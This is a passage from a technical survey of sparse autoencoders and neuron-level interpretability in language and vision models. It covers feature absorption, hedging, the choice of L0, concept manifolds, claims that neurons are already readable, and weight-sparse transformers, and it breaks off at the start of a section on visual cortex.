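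Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 across a range of dictionaries. It also notes a gap in the original proof, which shows that absorption lowers the loss in one simple family of dictionaries but doesn't show that the best possible dictionary has absorption.

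Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, largely closes that gap for the L1 objective. He proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another is. The dog example shows why. If the "Labrador" direction tilts slightly, from $c$ to $c + 0.1p$, a Labrador needs the "dog" latent at only 0.9 and the "Labrador" latent at 1.005, so L1 falls from 2 to 1.905 with no loss of accuracy. Any small tilt towards $p$ lowers L1, so training moves away from the dictionary a person would choose even if it starts there. Peng and colleagues' theorem that parents return in large dictionaries concerns a limit on the number of active latents, not an L1 penalty, so the two results are compatible.

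Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in top-k autoencoders. These have no L1 penalty, but absorption still frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

However, the spelling results may not show a simple hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 autoencoders trained on the same Gemma model. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these latents closely matched the letter. The one for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", and many seemed to track something like "the letter near the start". In one autoencoder, the "s" latent missed 682 tokens that start with s. Of those, 306 activated a latent for the fragment "st", which also responded to "estanding". The "st" latent isn't a child of "starts with S", because some of its tokens start with another letter. Zhang and colleagues conclude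 that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts. On this reading, the label "starts with S" was wrong from the beginning, though an overseer would get misses in either case.

The main proposed remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) explain in *Feature Hedging* that its training objective requires the first few latents to rebuild the input on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Suppose "dog" is in the smallest set and "Labrador" is not. If "dog" were inactive for Labradors, the smallest set would rebuild those inputs badly, so the objective penalises absorption. The remedy also has a drawback, because the smallest sets have too few latents for everything they must rebuild.

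### Splitting and composite features

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. This is called feature splitting, and it can be harmless. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l, which a person can easily recognise and combine. But a general concept may disappear as its special cases multiply.

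Dorrell treats splitting and absorption as versions of the same thing. Both replace overlapping categories with mutually exclusive ones, and in absorption one of the categories is "any dog without a latent of its own".

He also asks whether splitting would ever stop as dictionaries grow. Under the L1 objective, it essentially would not. When directions have length 1, the total activity of a code is at least the length of the vector it builds, and a single latent pointing straight at that vector reaches this minimum. With no limit on size, the best dictionary is therefore a lookup table, with a separate latent for every direction in which an input lies, except for inputs too close to the centre to be worth coding. Real dictionaries are far too small to become one, so they only show a tendency towards it.

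The same pressure combines independent features, as in the earlier table of the mouse, elephant, marble and truck. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with one active. A large dictionary may therefore have a latent for "blue square" but none for "blue" or "square".

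Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units cannot be divided further). They tested two of these properties.

- **Completeness.** They moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed information. Others duplicated what was already there, and some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as "blue square" would.
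- **Atomicity.** They trained a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the first one's dictionary directions. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

They conclude that no dictionary size is the correct one, and suggest trying several and keeping whichever suits the task.

The evidence that the dictionary is incomplete is strong. The Einstein result is harder to interpret, because people also have a concept of Einstein, and it is at least as natural as "famous person". A meta-SAE is itself a sparse code that favors short descriptions, so there is no special reason to treat the parts it finds as the basic units. The result does show that the dictionary can obscure what its latents have in common. Someone looking for everything the model treats as a scientist might have to collect hundreds of latents for individual people.

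Dictionary size limits how far composition can go. Five attributes with ten values each need 50 latents if each value gets its own, but 100,000 if each combination does, so a dictionary has room only for combinations common enough to justify a latent.

### Hedging

Absorption and composition get worse as dictionaries grow, but shrinking the dictionary causes another problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging. When a dictionary has no room for a feature, it mixes part of that feature into the latents for related features.

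Suppose "dog" occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with "Labrador" in 10%, and the dictionary has one latent. If the latent points exactly along "dog", the average squared error is 0.10, all of it from Labradors. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards "Labrador" raises the error slightly on other dogs but lowers it a lot on Labradors, and the average falls to 0.07. The best single latent is therefore a blend of the two concepts. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help here, because the blend is active on the same inputs as the pure "dog" latent. Dorrell concludes by another route that an optimal dictionary with a latent for "dog" and none for "Labrador" has to mix the "Labrador" direction into the "dog" latent, even if the two directions are at right angles.

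Hedging requires only a correlation between features, and almost every feature correlates with another. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative component of the other.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, added 64 latents and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, part of what they contained should move to the new latents, and the old latents' directions should shift along the new latents' directions. The old directions shifted this way more than chance would predict in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B at every size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below.

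The nested dictionaries in a Matryoshka autoencoder reduce absorption but increase hedging, because the smallest one is very narrow. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing how much each level counts in training, but neither problem went away.

### Choosing the wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0, the number of active latents, has a correct value, although researchers usually treat it as a free choice, lower for a simpler description or higher for a more accurate one. They created data from 50 artificial features, about 11 of which were active at a time, and trained autoencoders on it with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the autoencoder found every feature, and at 18 it still found many of them, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features.

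The reason is similar to hedging. When 11 features are present but only five latents may be active, each latent can reduce the error by including parts of other features that usually occur with its own. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Plotting error against L0, the standard way to compare autoencoders, would therefore rank the correct dictionary as worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a hypothetical example in a language model, where a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two topics rarely occur together.

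The proposed remedy is to choose the L0 at which the dictionary's directions overlap least. The reasoning is that directions that mix concepts share components and therefore overlap more. This method found the correct L0 in the artificial data, and in Gemma 2 2B it selected the L0 at which small sets of latents best detected known concepts. By this measure, most autoencoders in common use are too sparse.

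The measure is only a rough guide. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that overlapping directions interfere only when their latents are active together. A simple average over all pairs ignores this. The idea of a correct L0 also assumes that a true list of features exists, and we can be certain of that only in artificial data.

Even so, a better L0 seems to help with absorption. As Zhang and colleagues raised L0, the probability that a parent latent was active when its child was active rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99, but by the last stage the latents had become polysemantic. *A is for Absorption* describes a similar trade-off for the spelling task. Very sparse autoencoders produced latents with few false alarms and many misses, and less sparse ones did the reverse. An overseer who needs to catch nearly every case of deception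 might reasonably prefer an autoencoder whose L0 looks too high.

### Concepts that vary by degree

Properties such as size and formality are always present to some degree. A sparse code with no negative values represents them by splitting each scale in two. Dorrell shows that, when the sparsity penalty is small, the code uses one latent for a quantity that is at its minimum more than half the time, and two latents pointing in opposite directions for any other quantity. Earlier researchers had found such pairs in autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. This distortion is mild by human standards, since English also divides many scales into opposites such as "formal" and "informal".

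Circular concepts are more difficult. Language models place the days of the week roughly around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Two perpendicular axes are enough to describe the circle, but if its radius is 1, their average L1 penalty over seven evenly spaced days is about 1.27, compared with 1 for a separate latent for each day. Sparsity therefore favours seven latents, none of which represents "day of the week" or the order of the days. This is tolerable for days of the week, because people have a word for each one, but a continuous circle such as hue has no natural boundaries for dividing it into separate latents.

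Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied this in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). Most of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. A manifold here is a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a circle or a bent sheet. They found manifolds in the model's activity for days, years, ages, colours and temperatures. The model also seems to use them, since its predictions changed smoothly when the team gradually moved the model's activity from the region for Wednesday to the one for Thursday.

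An autoencoder can represent such a shape in three ways, according to Bhalla and colleagues.

- **Capture.** A small fixed group of latents acts as a coordinate system for the whole shape.
- **Shattering.** Each latent covers its own patch, and the patches hardly overlap.
- **Dilution.** Many latents cover overlapping patches of different sizes, with more of them than the shape needs.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports dilution in tests of five autoencoder designs, including Matryoshka. Among the latents for calendar years, many responded to the final digit, and so activated once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Two of the labels from the temperature curve were "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments".

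Those labels complicate the pessimists' argument, because "cold weather" and "the 1980s" are human concepts, and people also divide continuous scales into overlapping patches. The distortion is that someone reading the labels one at a time can't tell that cold and heat are two ends of one scale in the model. The boundaries between patches also depend partly on the autoencoder's design and settings. It is unclear how much of a model's activity consists of such curves. The team found these by writing sentences that varied one continuous property at a time, which works well for finding curves but doesn't measure how common they are.

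Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of the lost structure by grouping latents by which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This reassembled the curves for colour and temperature. It also revealed a curve they hadn't been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They consider the method a workaround because overlapping latents make the groups unreliable.

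*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective instead. Its dictionary consists of blocks of several directions each. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but an active block can use its directions in any combination. A circle then fits in one block of two directions, and the objective doesn't favor splitting it up. On artificial data made by adding such shapes together, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while an ordinary top-k autoencoder recovered about 53%. The data followed the assumption behind the method, so this mainly shows that the method works when its assumption is true.

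The results on vision models are more informative. Researchers had known for years that the image classifier InceptionV1 contains neurons that each detect curves within a narrow range of angles. They had also found more such detectors using sparse autoencoders. Fel and colleagues found a single block that was active at every angle and encoded the angle as a position within the block. In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, the average block used about three dimensions even when 16 were available.

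The rotation problem still applies within a block. The penalty depends only on the block's overall strength, so it gives no reason to expect one axis to match a human concept better than another. Fel and colleagues choose axes afterwards by how much variation each one explains. A block may therefore correspond to "curve" even though people have no word for what its individual coordinates represent.

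### What each design assumes

Block dictionaries assume that concepts occupy small groups of dimensions. Ordinary autoencoders also make geometric assumptions, which their users rarely state. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) identify these assumptions in *Projecting Assumptions* by examining where in activation space a latent can be active.

In a standard autoencoder, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. It can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else, which is impossible when the concept's examples lie in the middle of all the others. In a top-k autoencoder, only the $k$ largest latents stay active for each input, so the boundaries can be more complicated. This design works best when concepts lie in different directions from the centre and, because $k$ is the same for every input, when they all need the same number of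 latents.

*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a summary by the same group, describes what happens when these assumptions fail. On artificial data, when a flat boundary couldn't separate a cluster from the others, no latent in a standard autoencoder picked it out. Top-k autoencoders had large errors on clusters with more dimensions than $k$. The group's own design, SpaDE, measures the distance between an input and a set of learned examples, and lets the number of active latents vary. It handled both cases and also did well on a vision model and on a small model trained on artificial languages. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that different designs can reveal different concepts in the same model, and they don't claim that SpaDE is best everywhere.

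Zhang and colleagues state the flat-boundary limit as a theorem about sets. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains it and has no dents or holes. For a finite set of examples, one standard latent can separate a concept from the rest only if the hull of the concept and the hull of everything else don't touch. If several latents are used and the concept counts as present only when all of them are active, each can exclude different examples, so it is enough that no outside example falls within the concept's hull.

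Zhang and colleagues tested this by combining latents. On an artificial concept surrounded by others, the best standard latent had an F1 score of 0.41, where 1 would mean no misses or false alarms, and seven latents together reached 0.89. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, using five latents raised the score from 0.45 to 0.77. A concept can therefore be recoverable from a sparse code even if no single latent matches it. But choosing the latents required labelled examples, so this helps an overseer who already knows what to look for more than one who is reading through a dictionary to find out which concepts it contains.

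### Distortions that better training would not remove

A better training method probably wouldn't remove these distortions, because they can arise even when training starts from the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started from the correct dictionary for five artificial features, of which two were active on average, and set L0 slightly too low, at 1.8. Training moved the latents away from the true features and into mixtures of them. They also prove that whenever L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum.

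Absorption, splitting and composition follow from the sparsity term in the objective. Hedging, and the mixing caused by a low L0, follow from the reconstruction term when there are too few latents or too few of them can be active at once. Better optimisation of the same objective would only produce these distortions more reliably. Two autoencoders could also learn the same distortion, such as a latent for words starting with S other than "short", so agreement between machines doesn't by itself show that the shared latent matches a human concept.

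Training adds errors of its own. In another experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 gradually to the correct value during training. Autoencoders whose L0 started too high ended with the right features, but those whose L0 started too low stayed partly wrong. The single-pass encoder is another source of error. Dilution is harder to classify. It appeared in artificial data when $k$ was too high, so some of it may come from a poor setting rather than from sparsity itself.

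Dorrell used his conditions as a partial test of a real autoencoder, trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. He checked 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used in training and found no pair in which one latent was active only when the other was. The theory predicts this for a well-trained dictionary, but passing the test doesn't prove that a dictionary is optimal.

Dorrell found violations when he applied the same autoencoder to French, German or computer code. One latent responded to French loan words, which are rare in English. On French text, it was active much of the time, including whenever a particular grammatical latent was active. Its label was reasonable for the training text but misleading elsewhere. He suggests using the test, which is easy to run, as a warning that a dictionary no longer fits the text it is applied to.

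## The case that readable concepts arise without enforced sparsity

Most of the distortions that critics describe come from the dictionary researchers fit to a trained model. They wouldn't need the dictionary if they could read the model's own units. Some networks do seem to learn familiar concepts without a sparsity penalty. For example, image networks learn edge filters, and AlphaZero learned chess concepts that human players use. On this third view, the data, the task and the architecture determine which concepts a network forms, and a sparsity penalty adds little or only changes how the concepts appear to an observer.

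### How neurons came to look unreadable

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. Some of the classifier's neurons responded to several unrelated things, and the most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A car detector also passed its signal to neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" neurons that responded to unrelated things into pure features, or to train networks without such neurons.

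Superposition became the leading explanation for why several features share a neuron. It implied that those features might have nothing in common, so researchers would have to separate them before studying anything else. Sparse autoencoders became a standard way to separate them.

Early results from language models supported this approach. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and a blinded rater found the features far more interpretable than the neurons. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

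*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reported a more encouraging result. It examined 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and judged 76% of them interpretable.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition also wasn't the only possible cause of the neurons people couldn't read. The rotated system in the earlier table of animals and objects has two units for its two features, yet its units mix "animal" with "large".

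### A second look at InceptionV1

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, rejected the diagnosis he had helped to establish. He kept InceptionV1's size and training data but updated its architecture with later improvements meant to help deep layers learn. In the new version's last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's.

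He also trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks represented broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated features to share a neuron, the smallest networks should instead have had the most neurons that mixed unrelated features.

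Cammarata's networks had no sparsity penalty, but their concepts still became more specific as the networks grew. Some feature splitting may therefore result simply from greater capacity. This also weakens part of the case against sparse dictionaries, because critics attribute feature splitting to the sparsity penalty.

Cammarata thinks that he and his colleagues misread the two famous cases. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises his argument that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a more detailed account in Chinese, adds that fox faces and V-shaped jets of water also activate the neuron, while round things like balls and wheels suppress it.

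The mistake came partly from studying neurons by generating images that activated them as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contained so many cats and dogs that these images tended to include fur and whiskers, whatever the neuron detected. According to 高, Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the network and also studied what suppresses each neuron. The supposed dog neurons turned out to detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. The original interpretation also required later neurons to use a hidden car signal from that group, and Cammarata adds that none do.

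"V shape" is an ordinary human concept, so in this case the earlier label was wrong and the neuron was readable. A less favourable case is a language-model neuron Cammarata found, which first detected "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches. Every step makes sense, but people have no concept that covers both the letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata calls a neuron "clean" if its responses are connected for a reason, which is a weaker condition than the neuron matching a human concept.

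The same difference affects his best-known statistic. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. (Neurons in such models can take positive or negative values, and each sign counts as a pole.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one concept or several depends on the rater. A rater who knows that a neuron's responses may be connected is also more likely to find a connection, so we can't treat the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a measurement on a single scale.

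Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and several researchers doubted its broader conclusions. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

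### Testing neurons in a language model

The neurons discussed here are in the MLP layers of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Each neuron computes one number and multiplies it by a fixed vector. The layer adds the results to the residual stream, the running vector that later layers take as input. Before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder latents do. They then used neurons to trace circuits, the connected parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour.

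*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) supplied some of the technical evidence missing from the essay. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token.

Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons matter for each token. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

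Tigges and colleagues then traced which components drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. In this test, the similarity of the texts that activate a neuron is secondary. Two texts can belong to the same mode because the model processes them alike, even if a person sees no connection between them. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

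Finally, AI research agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways.

- A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Another test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
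- A model used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The third test is the most informative about match in use because it uses inputs the neurons had not already processed. It shows that inputs fitting the description activate the neuron, but not that the neuron is inactive on other inputs.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison is with random text. A passage about Colorado is easier to distinguish from a random passage than from one about Utah. This accuracy also produces many false alarms for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't, the judge raises about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

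*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the group inneratom-ai (2026), questions how far the sparsity result extends. The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Spread over its 62 layers, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, compared with 320 for Qwen.

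The Qwen figure leaves out the shared expert, which is always active alongside the experts that the router selects and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Inneratom-ai calculate that when the shared expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% if all active neurons are ranked together. The result still holds in a weaker form, since most neurons are dispensable on any one token, but someone reading a large model would have to follow far more neurons than the headline figure suggests.

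### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what each neuron contributes to the output, whereas most descriptions of neurons start with the inputs that activate them. Shone did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Dunlap works at Anthropic.

One of their examples is a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automatic description based on those inputs didn't include the name.

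Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to estimate which words a direction inside the model promotes. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

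The 1% figure covers only what a neuron adds in a given case, not the range of situations that activate it. The "John" neuron has one clear output but is active in situations that people consider unrelated. It also matches a word more closely than a concept, because only the name connects the password-cracking program with the evangelist. Knowing a neuron's output may be enough for an overseer who wants to predict what the model will output next, but it isn't enough to tell whether the model is representing password cracking.

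The result also depends on the lens, because a lens that missed one of two concepts in a neuron's output would make the neuron look cleaner than it is. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy slopes that corrupt the average, and they propose an improved version of the lens that mostly discards them.

Shone and Dunlap also studied factual knowledge, which researchers had considered a weak point of interpreting models through neurons because no single neuron seems to hold a fact. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons while parts of it remain readable.

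Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. An AI agent or a similarity search chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them and their outputs. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods. For some purposes, then, reading neurons directly can replace a trained dictionary, even if the neurons match human concepts imperfectly.

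### Sparsity that nobody enforced

These results are evidence against the need to enforce sparsity, but they don't show that readable concepts can do without it. An MLP layer's output is

$$\sum_i a_i w_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its fixed output vector. This has the same form as a sparse code, with the output vectors as the dictionary and the activations as the coefficients. If the model works nearly as well with only a few hundred strong activations per layer, it has learned something close to a sparse code without a penalty.

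The readable part of a neuron's activity is also the sparse part. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, and that descriptions work best for the strongest activations. Optimists about sparsity could take this as support, because their uniqueness theorems require sparse codes, whether a penalty or ordinary training produced the sparsity.

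The third view therefore contains a weaker claim, that nobody has to enforce sparsity, and a stronger one, that sparsity has nothing to do with readability. The 2026 results support the weaker claim. To test the stronger one, researchers would need to keep a network's activity dense, hold everything else equal, and check whether people can still read its neurons.

Even the weaker claim needs a qualification for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because its router activates only a few experts per token. This is a hard limit on activity during training, although it applies to groups of neurons rather than individual neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the router sorts tokens. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead. It hasn't run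 this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Against this explanation, Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly alike in his audits, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B are both dense.

Readable neurons also don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that a method for dividing MLP layers into working parts finds fewer active parts than there are neurons, whereas superposition in the neurons would suggest more. If she is right, neurons may need no further decomposition, while the residual stream still needs some kind of dictionary,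 for which the neurons' output vectors are one candidate.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components gave a more complete and more interpretable account of AlexNet, an early image classifier, than its neurons did. Principal components are the directions along which the network's activity varies most, and finding them involves no sparsity penalty, so this evidence against neurons doesn't favour sparse codes either. AlexNet is also older than the architectural changes to which Cammarata attributes the improvement.

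### Enforcing sparse connections

The strongest evidence that enforcing sparsity helps comes from models with sparse weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code, removing all but the largest weights after each training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. The team also mildly limited activations, allowing one in four to be nonzero, so the experiment doesn't test sparse weights alone.

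To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss with every other component frozen at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with similar overall prediction loss. Removing only the few components in a circuit badly damaged performance, which is good evidence that the model uses them.

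The string-closing circuit has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a part of a transformer that copies information between positions, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Penalising connections may avoid some of the distortions of penalising activity. A sparse autoencoder without negative values would need two latents for the two kinds of quotation mark, but in a network with penalised connections, a single neuron represents the contrast. In another circuit, one channel becomes more active as brackets are nested more deeply. Sparse activity tends to break up such graded quantities. These are simple, hand-picked cases, but they fit the theoretical result that sparse links can fix a network's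 axes even when its factors are always active.

The difference from Goodfire's findings may be smaller than it seems. Gao and colleagues count channels of the residual stream as well as neurons. The axes of a dense model's residual stream are arbitrary, but sparse weights fix them, because rotating the axes would make many zero weights nonzero. Some of the 16-fold improvement may therefore come from more readable residual stream channels rather than more readable neurons.

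Making weight-sparse models larger improves the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. As a possible workaround, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with small networks translating between the two. The results so far are preliminary.

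Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, later investigated whether people can understand individual weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules describing those places, such as "a word that follows a quotation mark".

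To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to repair at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to repair no more than 25%. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights whose rules passed on the text used to write the rules, on one new sample, and reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
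|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's weights were about six times as likely as the dense model's to pass the strictest test. But the test examines one weight at a time, and in a dense model many weights contribute a little to each effect, so a dense model could fail and still have readable neurons. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed.

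### Smaller circuits and human concepts

A small circuit has fewer parts to interpret, but we can't infer from its size whether those parts match human concepts. Gao and colleagues call size only a proxy for interpretability. They chose three circuits that seemed simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. When they checked components on the full range of training text, only some responded to just one thing. Their tasks also had human concepts built in, because people had designed each one around a distinction such as single versus double quotation marks.

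A readable unit can differ from the concept in its label, as in the bracket circuit. For a person, nesting depth is the number of brackets still open. The model instead averages an open-bracket signal over the preceding text. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, a flat list with one open bracket in five tokens scores 0.2. A nested list with two in 40 tokens scores only 0.05, although it is deeper. The "nesting depth" channel therefore tracks something closer to the density of open brackets.

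Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would confuse the model, and they did. The sparse circuit was simple enough to show that the model's concept differs from the human one, which is useful for oversight but is evidence against the two matching in use. Long lists also confused dense models of similar ability, so the shortcut probably comes from the task and the way attention averages over text, and sparse weights only made it easier to see.

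## What the match with early visual cortex shows

Sparse coding had its first major success in neuroscience, long before anyone applied it to language models. Many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond to edges, even though nobody labels V1's inputs. A sparse code trained on photographs develops filters that look much like these cells' receptive fields, so two very different systems seem to have arrived at the same kind of unit. Sparsity may explain the agreement, but it is also possible that almost any learner would find edges in photographs.

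### Simple cells and Gabor filters

A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark that drives it. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* describes the two main types of cell that the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats. A simple cell roughly adds the light in some parts of its receptive field and subtracts the light in others. A complex cell combines several such sums nonlinearly, so it can respond to the same edge at slightly different positions.

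Neuroscientists usually describe a simple cell's receptive field with a Gabor function, which is a set of stripes that fades out away from the centre:

$$g(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x+\phi)$$

Here $x$ runs across the stripes and $y$ runs along them. The frequency $f$ sets how fine the stripes are, $\phi$ shifts them sideways, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how far the pattern extends. Such a filter is localized (it covers a small part of the view), oriented (its stripes have a direction) and bandpass (it does not respond to patterns much finer or coarser than its own). With only two or three visible stripes, it detects edges or lines.

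### Learning filters from photographs

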